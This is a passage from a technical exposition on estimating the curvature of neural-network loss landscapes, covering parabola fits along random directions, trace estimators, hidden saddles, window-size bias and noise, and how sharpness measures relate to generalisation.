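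The two losses can also have different curvatures. *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) finds that, for an image classifier with 100 classes, the test loss changed much faster than the training loss along the steepest directions of the training loss. This suggests that the test loss is not simply the training loss shifted sideways, since its curvature would then be similar. The losses themselves can also differ greatly. Böttcher and Wheeler report a training loss of 0.0009 and a test loss of 0.29 for ResNet-56, an image classifier with about 856,000 weights.

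The training loss is the natural choice for testing the PAC-Bayes and description-length arguments about flatness, because both concern how well a network still fits its training examples when noise is added to its weights. Curvature of the test loss is harder to interpret, because the usual classification loss is flatter where predictions are confident. A network that does badly on test data is likely to be unsure about more of it, so its test loss may be sharper partly because it generalises badly.

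A weight-decay penalty in the loss also increases the fitted curvature. A penalty of ½α‖w‖² adds α‖η‖², and for a Gaussian direction ‖η‖² is about N. With α = 0.0005 and 266,000 weights, the penalty adds about 133. Izmailov and colleagues include such a penalty in their plots of training loss.

Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, further complicates the measurement. It rescales the outputs of units using averages stored during training. Li and colleagues perturb all the weights except the batch-normalisation parameters. Izmailov and colleagues recompute the stored averages after they average the weights, which takes an extra pass over the training data. Recomputing the stored averages at every grid point would roughly double the computation, and it would measure something slightly different, because the network would then adjust to each perturbation.

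### Data, grid and polynomial

Computing the loss on a batch instead of the whole dataset saves time, but every point on the line should use the same batch. If each point uses a fresh batch, and each loss therefore has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the error in the three-point curvature has standard deviation √6 × s/r². With s = 0.005 and r = 0.1, this is 1.2, which is large for a curvature of 8. If the batch stays the same, most of the error cancels, because a batch of difficult examples raises all three losses together.

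The result is then the curvature for that batch, which differs from the curvature for the full dataset but matches it on average over batches, though only if the direction does not depend on the batch. Mutschler and Zell compared the full training loss with the loss on the batch whose gradient had set the direction, and found that the batch's loss was consistently steeper around the starting point. Randomness inside the network, such as dropout, causes the same problem as fresh batches. Goodfellow and colleagues switched off dropout for their finest grids because it would have produced artefacts.

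More grid points reduce the effect of independent errors, but inefficiently. In the example above, going from 3 points to 50 lowers the error in the curvature from 1.2 to 0.46. Repeating the three-point measurement with fresh batches, using about the same number of evaluations, would lower it to 0.3, because points halfway between the center and the ends of the window add little information about c. If the data stay the same and the loss has no randomness, extra points are mainly useful for checking whether the curve is a parabola.

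If the loss is not quadratic over the fitted range, a symmetric grid keeps a cubic term from changing c, though the term still changes the fitted slope. A quartic term dξ⁴, however, adds dr² to c in the three-point formula. For example, the loss 1000x⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, but three points with r = 0.1 give c = 10 and a fitted curvature of 20. Adding ξ³ and ξ⁴ to the polynomial removes this bias. On a grid of five points, it also makes the fitted curvature nearly six times as sensitive to noise, so a higher order is worthwhile only when the losses are precise.

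There is good evidence that a parabola fits the loss well for modest steps. Mutschler and Zell trained ResNet-20 for 10,000 steps and measured the full training loss along the line of every step, at 167 points from −0.5 to 0.5. A parabola fitted every line with a small error. However, these were gradient descent directions rather than random ones, and each had length 1. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fits the exponent instead of assuming it is 2. For a loss that measures a language model's behaviour, the exponent was 2.002 on random directions, and the same program returned 4.00 on an artificial quartic.

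A parabola can fit badly when the quantity is a benchmark score and the steps are large. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the performance of language models along a random Gaussian direction stays almost constant inside a basin and then collapses at its edge. The curve remains smooth on benchmarks based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers. A fit should therefore use the loss rather than accuracy, and the curvature estimate 2c is more useful when reported with the fitting error.

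### Directions and averages

A direction η of N independent Gaussian numbers has a length of about √N, which is 516 for the digit classifier with 266,000 weights. Some researchers, including Izmailov and colleagues, divide η by its length, which changes the scale of ξ and the fitted curvature. A step of 0.001 along the Gaussian direction becomes 0.516 along the unit-length one, and the curvature falls by a factor of N, so a fitted curvature of 8 becomes 0.00003. Both conventions are valid, but their curvatures and windows cannot be compared without conversion.

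With several directions, one can fit each curve and average the curvatures, or average the curves and fit once. For a least-squares fit on a common grid, both give the same answer, because c is a weighted sum of the losses. Fitting each curve first is still better because it shows how much the curvature varies between directions. The order matters for medians, logarithms and any other operation that is not a weighted sum.

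Böttcher and Wheeler give an example with random planes instead of lines, in a landscape with 500 curvatures of 1, 500 of −1 and one of zero. Each plane has a 2 by 2 Hessian. Averaging these matrices and then taking the eigenvalues gives zero for both, so the landscape looks flat. Averaging the eigenvalues of the separate planes gives one positive and one negative value, which correctly indicates a saddle.

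Fitting along more directions gives a more precise estimate of one network's curvature, but measuring how much networks trained in the same way differ requires more training runs. Ten directions through each of five networks yield 50 fits but only five independent networks, so a comparison between training methods should first average the curvatures within each network.

### Cost in forward passes

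A forward pass runs the network on its inputs to get the outputs and the loss, without computing any gradient. The three-point method needs two passes over the data for each direction, plus one for L(0), which all directions share. Ten directions take 21 passes for one network. A grid of 50 points along each of ten directions takes 2,500 passes for five networks.

Li and colleagues report that a plot of ResNet-56 with 51 by 51 points, which required 2,601 passes, took about an hour on four graphics processors of the time. At that speed, the 21 passes would take about half a minute. Mutschler and Zell's study of every training step required 1.67 million passes, which was feasible only because they cut the dataset to 8% of its original size.

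The fit needs no second derivatives because the curvature can be estimated from differences between losses. In L(r) + L(−r) − 2L(0), the constant and the slope cancel, leaving r²ηᵀHη plus terms of fourth order and higher. The standard alternative, Hutchinson's method, computes ηᵀHη by differentiating the gradient once more. This is exact for each direction and doesn't require choosing a range of steps, but the software must support second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues point out that Flash Attention, a fast implementation of a central operation in language models, typically doesn't. Böttcher and Wheeler acknowledge that the fit may be less accurate than Hutchinson's method, because the user has to find a range of steps where the loss is close to quadratic and sample enough points in it.

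Kalra and colleagues also use forward passes, but they measure the loss along the direction of the next training update. They search for the smallest learning rate at which that update would raise the loss, first by doubling or halving a guess and then by repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains it. Their measure, critical sharpness, is 2 divided by this learning rate. Once the update direction is known, the search usually takes five or six forward passes. They applied the method to language models with up to 7 billion weights.

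Critical sharpness does not replace the random line, because the update direction gives more weight to some curvatures than to others. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. In the valley ½(100x² + y²), it is 50.5 where the gradient is equally large along both axes and close to 100 where the gradient points almost entirely along x. The average fitted curvature over Gaussian lines is 101 at every point of the valley.

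## What the fitted curvature measures

Two random lines through the same trained network usually give different fitted curvatures, even if a parabola fits both perfectly. The average over many lines is the trace of the Hessian. The scatter around that average depends on whether the curvature is spread over many directions or concentrated in a few.

### Mean and variance

For steps small enough that the second-order expansion holds, the fitted curvature equals ηᵀHη. Let zᵢ be the component of η along the i-th eigenvector of H. There are no cross terms between eigenvectors, so

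ηᵀHη = λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λ_N z_N²

A Gaussian direction is equally likely to point any way, so the zᵢ are again independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square of such a number has mean 1 and variance 2, which gives

mean of ηᵀHη = Σᵢ λᵢ = trace(H)

variance of ηᵀHη = 2 Σᵢ λᵢ²

Avron and Toledo (2011), in *Randomized Algorithms for Estimating the Trace of an Implicit Symmetric Positive Semi-Definite Matrix*, give the same variance. Averaging over S independent directions divides it by S, so the standard error as a fraction of the trace is

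relative error = √(2 Σᵢ λᵢ² / S) / |Σᵢ λᵢ|

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this reduces to √(2/(kS)). The table shows the formula applied to the digit classifier with 266,000 weights.

| Curvature of the network | Error from 1 line | Error from 10 lines | Lines for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all 266,000 directions | 0.27% | 0.09% | 1 |
| Equal in 100 directions, zero elsewhere | 14% | 4.5% | 2 |
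| All in one direction | 141% | 45% | 200 |

One line is enough to measure the curvature of a network that curves equally in every direction, however large the network is. If one eigenvalue λ dominates, the fitted curvature is about λz², where z is a standard normal variable, and it varies widely between lines. Half of all lines give less than 0.45λ, 8% give less than 0.01λ, and 5% give more than 3.8λ. The mean is the right average to report because the median over lines would be less than half the trace.

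Most matrices fall between these extremes. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) tests trace estimators on matrices with 5,000 eigenvalues that shrink at different rates. For one Gaussian direction, the formula gives an error of 89% when the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i² and about 3% when it is 1/√i.

Half the variance of the fitted curvatures across lines estimates Σλᵢ². If no eigenvalue is negative, the top eigenvalue lies between Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ and √(Σλᵢ²). For the valley ½(100x² + y²), these limits are 99.02 and 100.005, so random lines alone would almost determine the top eigenvalue of 100. For the round bowl ½(60x² + 60y²), they are 60 and 85. The limits move further apart as more directions share the curvature. Estimating the variance also takes many lines. With 100 lines and one dominant eigenvalue, the error is about 37%.

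Directions with entries chosen at random from +1 and −1 also give the trace on average. A lemma in *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) implies that their variance is never larger than that of Gaussian directions. How much smaller it is depends on the valley's orientation. In the two-weight example, every such direction gives exactly 101 if the valley lies along the axes, but if it lies at 45 degrees to them, half the directions give 200 and half give 2. Gaussian directions have a standard deviation of 141 in both cases. Meyer and colleagues consider the two kinds of direction similar in practice.

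### Saddles that look like minima

The trace adds up positive and negative curvatures, so a random line can easily miss directions in which the loss falls. Böttcher and Wheeler demonstrate this with an artificial landscape of 1,001 weights:

L(w) = ½w₁₀₀₁(w₁² + … + w₈₀₀² − w₈₀₁² − … − w₁₀₀₀²)

The gradient is zero at the point where w₁₀₀₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0. There are 800 curvatures of +1, 200 of −1 and one of zero, so the point is a saddle. The trace is 800 − 200 = 600. The squares of the curvatures add up to 1,000, so the fitted curvature along a random line has a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45.

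Fewer than one random line in 10⁴¹ would curve downwards, because its curvature would have to be more than 13 standard deviations below the mean. The loss falls along 200 of the 1,000 axes, but a random line changes all the weights together, so the 800 upward curvatures outweigh the 200 downward ones.

Böttcher and Wheeler compared their parabola fits with Hutchinson's method on two landscapes, including this one, using the same random directions for both methods. Along any line through the saddle, the loss has only a quadratic and a cubic term, and the cubic term does not change c on a symmetric grid. The fit therefore returns ηᵀHη exactly, apart from rounding, for any window, so the two methods must agree on this landscape. The test confirms the algebra but does not measure the fit's accuracy for a real network, where terms of fourth and higher order also matter.

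The average curvatures converged slowly, so Böttcher and Wheeler needed 1,000 to 10,000 random projections to keep them within about 2 to 4 of their true values. This is consistent with the variance formula, which gives a standard error of 1.4 for 1,000 lines.

Random planes are slightly better than lines at revealing a saddle, because a plane contains many directions. In a larger version of the example, with 1,000 curvatures of +1 and 800 of −1, the loss falls along 44% of the axes. Böttcher and Wheeler drew 10,000 random planes through this saddle, and only about 0.5% of the planes showed it. When they used 500 curvatures of each sign, about 70% of the planes showed the saddle.

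Böttcher and Wheeler also dispute a statement by Li and colleagues that the curvatures in a random plot are weighted averages of the full Hessian's eigenvalues, arguing that they are weighted averages of its entries. For a line, both descriptions are correct, because the sum of λᵢzᵢ² is a sum of eigenvalues with nonnegative weights. Both are also correct for the largest and smallest curvatures within a plane. So a downward curve on a small enough scale proves that H has a negative eigenvalue, but an upward curve does not rule one out.

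### Two image classifiers

Böttcher and Wheeler found the same problem in two networks that Li and colleagues had trained on small colour photographs. The largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues were 5007.9 and −16.4 for ResNet-56, and 1937.5 and −109.1 for DenseNet-121, which has 6,956,298 weights. The negative eigenvalues show that both networks were at saddles, although they looked like minima in plots along random directions.

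These eigenvalues show why a random line rarely reveals the saddle. If ResNet-56 had only these two curvatures, a Gaussian line would curve downwards when 5007.9z₁² is smaller than 16.4z₂², which happens 3.6% of the time. For DenseNet-121, the figure would be 15%. The full networks also have many smaller positive curvatures, which make downward-curving lines rarer.

The top eigenvalue also limits how precisely a few lines can measure the trace. In ResNet-56 it contributes a standard deviation of √2 × 5007.9, or about 7,080, to the fitted curvature along a plain Gaussian line. Averaging over ten lines leaves a standard error of at least 2,240, which is too large to reliably distinguish two such networks whose traces differ by 2,000.

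Following a hidden downhill direction does not necessarily produce a better network. In DenseNet-121, a step of about 0.2 along the direction of most negative curvature reduced the training loss more than tenfold, but Böttcher and Wheeler report that the test loss there was large. The results were better for two small networks, one with two layers and one with ten, that they trained to reproduce a smooth curve. A plane through the steepest upward and downward directions contained points with a lower training loss than the best point in a random plane, by more than 9% for the two-layer network and 26% for the ten-layer one. The test loss at those points was about 1% and 6% lower, respectively.

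Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in random projections as a measure of generalisation. A plot can look flat when large curvatures of opposite sign cancel. This can happen in their artificial saddle, which has 500 curvatures of each sign and a trace of zero.

It is less clear how much cancellation happens in trained networks. The most negative curvature was only 0.3% as large as the top eigenvalue in ResNet-56, and 6% in DenseNet-121, but thousands of small negative eigenvalues could still add up to a large total. The spread of fitted curvatures across lines can reveal cancellation, because cancellation reduces their mean but not their variance, which depends on the squares of the eigenvalues. In the saddle with a trace of zero, the fitted curvature still has a standard deviation of 45, while in a flat region it would be zero along every line.

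### Total curvature and curvature per weight

If we divide η by its length, the average curvature over random lines changes from the trace of the Hessian to the trace divided by N. Böttcher and Wheeler call this the mean curvature. It is the average eigenvalue of the Hessian. It is also the average diagonal entry, as Skorski (2020) points out in *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator*.

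For a single network, the choice only changes the units. It can reverse a comparison between networks of different sizes, as in this example:

| Network | Weights | Trace | Trace per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 266,000 | 1,000 | 0.0038 |
| Large | 2,660,000 | 2,000 | 0.0008 |

The large network is twice as sharp as the small one when measured by the trace, but five times as flat when measured by the average curvature per weight. The trace applies when every weight receives noise of the same standard deviation, in which case the large network's loss rises more. The average applies when the whole displacement has a fixed length. The large network's loss then rises less, because the displacement is spread over ten times as many weights and each of them moves less.

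The average curvature per weight can also change without any change in the network's output. If we add a million weights that have no effect on the output, the trace stays the same, because the new directions have no curvature, but the average falls.

Something similar may happen in very large networks. Böttcher and Wheeler cite a theorem by Cooper on networks with more weights than they need to fit their data. At a global minimum, the number of positive eigenvalues equals the number of training examples times the number of outputs, and all the other eigenvalues are zero. With 50,000 photographs and ten classes, there would be 500,000 curved directions, leaving zero curvature in 42% of ResNet-56's directions and 93% of DenseNet-121's. This is only a rough guide, because the usual classification loss has no exact minimum at finite weights. But it suggests that the average curvature per weight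 can be low simply because a network has many spare weights. Pruning changes the number of weights too, so anyone comparing dense and pruned networks has to state which average they use.

Dividing by the length also removes a small source of error, since Gaussian directions vary slightly in length. If all eigenvalues are equal, every unit-length line gives the same curvature. If one eigenvalue dominates, the relative error is still about 141%, because the error depends on the line's direction.

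### Other ways to measure curvature

Most alternatives to fitting a parabola multiply the Hessian H by a vector v. The product Hv is the gradient of the scalar gᵀv, where g is the gradient of the loss.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola along random lines | Trace | Two forward passes per line, plus one shared by all lines | No |
| Hutchinson's method | Trace | One Hessian product per random vector | Yes |
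| Power iteration or Lanczos | Largest or smallest eigenvalues | Up to hundreds of Hessian products | Yes |
| Plot along Hessian eigenvectors | Shape of the loss in the directions of extreme curvature | The eigenvectors, plus a grid of forward passes | Yes |
| Critical sharpness | Curvature along the next training update | Five or six forward passes | No |

Hutchinson's method and the parabola fit both compute ηᵀHη, so they have the same sampling error when they use the same random directions. Unlike the fit, Hutchinson's method also computes the vector Hη, which newer methods use to reduce the error.

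The Hutch++ method of Meyer and colleagues uses a third of its Hessian products to multiply random vectors by H, which turns them towards the steepest directions. It uses another third to compute the trace exactly within the space these vectors span, and the rest to estimate what remains with Hutchinson's method. The exact computation removes the few large eigenvalues that cause most of the error in the random estimate. For a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, a variant with 402 products has an error of at most 1% of the trace. With one dominant eigenvalue, 402 random lines would give an error of 7%, and reducing it to 1% would take 20,000 lines.

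A parabola fit cannot match this speed because it yields only the number ηᵀHη, not the vector Hη. Meyer and colleagues cite a proof that any method restricted to such numbers needs on the order of 1/ε² of them to guarantee a relative error of ε, even if it chooses each direction based on earlier results. Hutch++ needs on the order of 1/ε matrix-vector products, but it loses most of this advantage when many eigenvalues have similar sizes. *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) notes that, for matrices in general, no known method improves on Hutchinson's rate when the error is measured relative to √(Σλᵢ²).

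In *Two Variations on the XTrace Algorithm*, Hallman (2025) tested two changes to XTrace, a more recent estimator of this kind, on synthetic matrices. Averaging over rotated test vectors helped only slightly, but using every vector that repeated multiplication produces could improve the results significantly.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H. Each multiplication scales the component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue. In the two-weight valley, the vector (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) and then (10,000, 1), so it lines up with the steep axis almost immediately. If the second eigenvalue is 95% of the first, however, it takes about 90 multiplications to shrink the second component to 1% of the first.

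Finding the most negative eigenvalue takes an extra step, because power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. Böttcher and Wheeler first find the top eigenvalue and subtract it from all the others, so that the most negative one has the largest absolute value. For ResNet-56, −16.4 becomes −5024.3 and any zero eigenvalue becomes −5007.9. These are so close that plain power iteration would need about 1,400 multiplications to reduce the unwanted component to 1%. Böttcher and Wheeler instead use a Lanczos method, which combines the vectors from successive multiplications rather than relying on the last one, and usually needs far fewer multiplications.

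Böttcher and Wheeler recommend plotting the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For both image classifiers, these plots showed saddles that plots along random directions had missed, though the downhill direction in ResNet-56 was still hard to see without enlarging the middle of the plot. These plots cover only two extreme directions out of hundreds of thousands, so they are a poor guide to how the network responds to random noise.

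**Critical sharpness.** The measure that Kalra and colleagues use for language models is 2 divided by the learning rate at which the next training update would start to raise the loss. Their search finds that rate to within about 6%. If the loss is quadratic along the update direction Δ, critical sharpness equals

ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg

For gradient descent, Δ is the gradient, and this ratio cannot exceed the top eigenvalue, though it can be much smaller. Kalra and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which the critical learning rate reached 40 divided by the top eigenvalue, which makes the critical sharpness one-twentieth of that eigenvalue.

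The two measures can also change at different times. When Kalra and colleagues trained a small image classifier on all the data at every step, its top eigenvalue rose steadily to 2 divided by the learning rate, the limit for stable training. Critical sharpness stayed almost constant at first and then jumped to the same limit, probably because the gradient did not point along the direction of greatest curvature until late in the eigenvalue's rise. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually from the start.

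In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it. These measurements are approximate because Kalra and colleagues had to use batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and rebuild the running averages that the training algorithm, Adam, keeps for each weight. Adam also rescales the update for each weight, so the result reflects a rescaled Hessian and is not directly comparable with the trace or top eigenvalue of H.

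Kalra and colleagues also measure how one loss curves along an update computed from another loss. They used this to decide how much general text to mix into further training on mathematics. The measurements suggested about 70% general text, and in training runs about 60% gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

Critical sharpness is harder to use for comparing networks after training. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so there is no update direction. Close to a minimum, the direction depends heavily on which examples are in the batch. Random lines avoid this problem because their directions do not depend on the data.

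## How far from the minimum to measure

The fitted curvature estimates the trace of the Hessian only if the window from −r to r is narrow enough for the loss to be close to a parabola. Widening the window brings in higher-order terms, while narrowing it makes the estimate more sensitive to any noise in the losses.

### Bias in a wide window

Suppose the loss along the line is

L(ξ) = a + bξ + cξ² + pξ³ + qξ⁴

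The fitted c is a weighted sum of the losses, so each term adds to it separately. The cubic term adds nothing on a symmetric grid, because the sums of odd powers vanish. On a dense grid from 0 to r, it would add 1.5pr.

The quartic term does not cancel. On a dense, even grid from −r to r, the averages of ξ², ξ⁴ and ξ⁶ are r²/3, r⁴/5 and r⁶/7. The quartic term changes the fitted coefficient by q times the covariance of ξ⁴ and ξ², divided by the variance of ξ²:

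q × (r⁶/7 − r⁶/15) / (r⁴/5 − r⁴/9)

= q × (8r⁶/105) / (4r⁴/45)

= (6/7)qr²

The fitted quadratic coefficient is therefore c + (6/7)qr². With c = 4 and q = 100, it is 4.86 for r = 0.1 and about 90 for r = 1. The curvature is twice the quadratic coefficient, so the true value is 8, but the fit with r = 1 gives about 179. At a step of 0.1, the quadratic term adds 0.04 to the loss and the quartic term adds 0.01. At a step of 1, the quadratic term adds 4 and the quartic term adds 100.

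If q is negative, a wide window understates the curvature. With c = 4 and q = −100, a window of r = 0.1 gives 3.14. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained several image classifiers with gradient descent until the loss had almost stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient. It grew more slowly than a parabola, and the quadratic approximation held only very close to the minimum. Over a longer range, one network had a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one, both along the gradient and along a random direction. A much wider window could miss such a sharp well almost entirely.

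### Noise in a narrow window

In the three-point estimate of c, independent errors with standard deviation s give L(r) + L(−r) − 2L(0) a variance of s² + s² + 4s² = 6s², so the standard deviation of the estimate is

s√6 / (2r²)

For s = 0.001, the noise is 0.12 at r = 0.1 and 12 at r = 0.01, where it is three times as large as c. Making the window ten times narrower makes the noise a hundred times larger.

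Using the same batch at every point removes most of this noise. The remaining noise is the difference between the batch's curvature and the full dataset's, and it does not grow as the window shrinks.

Rounding error sets the lower limit on r. If each loss has a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, which is plausible in 32-bit arithmetic, the error in c is about 0.001 at r = 0.01 but 12 at r = 0.0001. The 16-bit formats common for language models round much more coarsely, so r must be larger.

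### Choosing and checking the window

For the three-point estimate, the bias is qr² and the noise is s√6/(2r²). The mean squared error is smallest where the two are equal, at r⁴ = s√6/(2q). With q = 100 and s = 0.001, the best r is 0.059, where the bias and the noise are each 0.35, or 9% of c. The best r is proportional to the fourth root of s, so reducing s by a factor of 10,000 reduces the best r by only a factor of 10.

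Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a general formula for balancing the two errors when the noise has a known upper limit. If no loss is off by more than 0.001, it gives r = 0.067 for this example. The formula requires q, which is usually unknown, so they also propose a search that does not estimate it separately. The search combines several losses so that every term below the fourth order cancels, then divides the result by the noise level. One suitable combination is

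(L(−2r) − 4L(−r) + 6L(0) − 4L(r) + L(2r)) / 16

Noise alone cannot raise this ratio above 1. If the ratio is below a lower limit set slightly above 1, noise dominates and the window should be wider. If it is well above that limit, the quartic term dominates and the window should be narrower. In the example, the quartic term contributes 15 to the ratio at r = 0.1, 3 at r = 0.067 and 0.0015 at r = 0.01.

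A simpler check is to halve the window and fit again. With c = 4 and q = 100, the dense-grid estimate falls from 4.86 at r = 0.1 to 4.21 at r = 0.05. Halving r divides the quartic bias by four, so (4 × 4.21 − 4.86)/3 gives about 3.99, close to c. If the estimate keeps changing as r shrinks, either the window is still too wide or noise dominates the estimate.

A positive quartic term also shows up in the residuals, the differences between the measured losses and the parabola. They form a W shape, positive in the middle and at both ends and negative at about 0.65r on each side. This pattern is more informative than the overall quality of the fit. For r = 1 in the example, the parabola explains 92% of the variance in the losses, even though its curvature is 22 times too large.

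Finally, one can add ξ³ and ξ⁴ to the polynomial and see whether c changes. On a dense grid, the larger polynomial makes the estimate of c 3.5 times as noisy. With 50 points, s = 0.001 and r = 0.1, the noise rises from about 0.05 to 0.17, which is still much smaller than the bias of 0.86 that the extra terms remove. In a very wide window, terms of sixth and higher order also matter, so adding ξ³ and ξ⁴ is not enough.

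Published losses for some small language models show how much the window can affect the fitted curvature. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* lists the losses of models about the size of GPT-2 after Gaussian noise was added to their weights. One was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and two with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) at different radii. The table gives the curvatures fitted to these losses, assuming the loss rises equally on both sides of the trained weights.

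| Window r | AdamW | SAM, radius 0.1 | SAM, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 800 |
| 0.02 | 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.035 | 7,300 | 5,700 | 3,000 |

The AdamW model's curvature more than quadruples and does not level off in the narrower windows, so even 1,600 may be too high an estimate of the trace. The three models rank in the same order in every row. However, the published losses have only two decimals, and rounding could change the values in the top row by up to about 230, so the difference between the first two models may not be real there, though it is clear in the wider windows.

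### Steps from −1 to 1

Lange and Sprekeler fitted parabolas over steps from −1 to 1 along Gaussian directions that they did not rescale. A step of 1 moves each weight by about 1, far more than the size of a typical weight.

Their image classifier had two convolutional layers, with 8 and 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights. Each filter in the second layer takes 8 × 25 = 200 inputs. A common rule for choosing starting weights would give these weights a standard deviation of √(2/200) = 0.1. If the trained weights are of similar size, the noise matches them at a step of 0.1 and is ten times as large at a step of 1. The trained weights are then larger than the noise in only a tenth of the window.

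Towards the ends of the window, the network is therefore close to one with random weights. If it uses ReLU units and its biases are negligible, doubling all the weights in its three layers multiplies its outputs by eight. The loss then grows roughly with the cube of the step, regardless of the curvature at the minimum. A parabola fitted over this range may still differ between networks, but its curvature does not estimate the trace.

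Large networks can fail after much smaller steps. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that noise of 0.006 reduced the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, from 0.88 to zero on a coding benchmark. A step of 1 would be more than 160 times as large.

Böttcher and Wheeler recovered the trace with a window of ±0.05, but on artificial landscapes with no quartic term. For the AdamW language model, a step of 0.035 raises the loss from 3.05 to 7.41. Filter normalisation, which both pairs of researchers used for their two-dimensional plots of real networks, makes the step size more meaningful. But a step of 1 then adds noise as large as the filters themselves, so a curvature fit would still need much smaller steps.

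### Finite-scale sharpness and generalisation

A measurement that goes beyond the quadratic region may still help predict generalisation. Cheng and colleagues compared the trace and top eigenvalue of the Hessian with finite-scale versions of both. Their finite-scale trace is

(average of L(w + σε) − L(w)) / σ²

where each entry of ε is a standard normal number multiplied by the size of the corresponding weight, as in adaptive sharpness. Because ε and −ε are equally likely, this is exactly the three-point estimate of c with r = σ, averaged over random lines whose directions are scaled to the weights. It tends to half the trace of the correspondingly scaled Hessian as σ shrinks. For their main results, Cheng and colleagues used σ = 0.50, which changes a typical weight by half its size and reverses the sign of about one weight in 44.

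They studied 12 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm, using small colour photographs. For each combination, they trained 48 to 60 networks, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They kept only those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 networks per combination.

Following the PAC-Bayes bound, they paired each sharpness measure with a measure of complexity. One was the parameter norm, which is the length of the weight vector. Another was the function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average over the classes. They also tried two norms based on products of weights or layers, which gave less consistent results.

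Cheng and colleagues did not combine sharpness and complexity into one score. They looked only at pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity. If that network had the larger generalisation gap, they counted a contradiction. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these pairs that are contradictions. Take three networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Generalisation gap |
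|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

A is lower than B on both measures and has a smaller gap, as expected. A is also lower than C on both measures but has a larger gap, which contradicts the expectation. The pair B and C does not count because each is lower on one measure. The rate is therefore 50%, roughly what measures unrelated to generalisation would give.

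The next table shows the contradiction rates for eight combinations. In each cell, the left number uses the ordinary trace and the right number uses the finite-scale trace at σ = 0.50. For the trace alone, every pair of networks counts. The vision transformers were trained with AdamW and the others with SGD. "Plain" networks have no batch normalisation or, for the vision transformer, no layer normalisation, which plays a similar role.

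| Network | Trace alone (%) | With parameter norm (%) | With function norm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.4 → 13.3 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| ResNet18, plain | 63.4 → 19.1 | 49.5 → 3.4 | 4.1 → 1.5 |
| VGG13 | 63.3 → 21.2 | 13.4 → 6.0 | 8.2 → 2.8 |
| VGG13, plain | 56.8 → 17.5 | 61.0 → 3.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |
| WideResNet | 46.0 → 5.8 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 4.6 → 1.7 |
| WideResNet, plain | 58.1 → 46.3 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 27.7 → 31.3 |
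| Vision transformer | 84.8 → 26.6 | 39.8 → 7.0 | 40.6 → 9.4 |
| Vision transformer, plain | 39.4 → 32.0 | 24.5 → 39.5 | 16.7 → 12.8 |

The largest improvements with the parameter norm are for the plain ResNet18, from 49.5% to 3.4%, and the plain VGG13, from 61.0% to 3.0%. The two percentages for each network are based on different sets of pairs, because changing the sharpness measure also changes which pairs count. But the finite-scale trace also does better on its own, where the pairs are the same, so the change in pairs does not fully explain the improvement.

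The choice of complexity measure also matters. With the function norm, the ordinary trace had a contradiction rate of only 4.1% for the plain ResNet18, which left little room for improvement. For the ResNet18 and VGG13 networks trained with AdamW instead of SGD, the ordinary trace had contradiction rates of 18% to 44% with the same norm, and the finite-scale trace reduced them to between 3.6% and 6.7%.

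The scale usually mattered more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue. For the plain VGG13 with the parameter norm, the top eigenvalue gave 59.0% and its finite-scale version 5.6%, close to the figures for the trace. However, the same σ corresponds to different distances for the two measures, because the finite-scale top eigenvalue uses directions of length 1 before scaling to the weights, while the Gaussian directions used for the trace have length about √N.

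The plain WideResNet is the main failure. The best of the 16 pairs of measures used the ordinary trace and had a contradiction rate of 27.7%. Replacing that trace with the finite-scale trace raised the rate to 31.3%. The function norm alone gave 29.1%, so sharpness added almost nothing. The sample was not particularly small, since 47 of the 48 networks met the limit on training loss. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures would help or some third factor is missing. The finite-scale trace also did worse for the plain vision transformer with the parameter norm, raising the contradiction rate from 24.5% to 39.5%.

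Pooling different kinds of networks can hide such failures. When Cheng and colleagues combined 223 networks from six of the settings, including the plain WideResNet, the finite-scale trace gave 30.7% contradictions with the parameter norm but only 2.7% with the function norm. However, fewer than 5% of the possible pairs in that pool consist of two plain WideResNets.

### Predicting without measuring curvature

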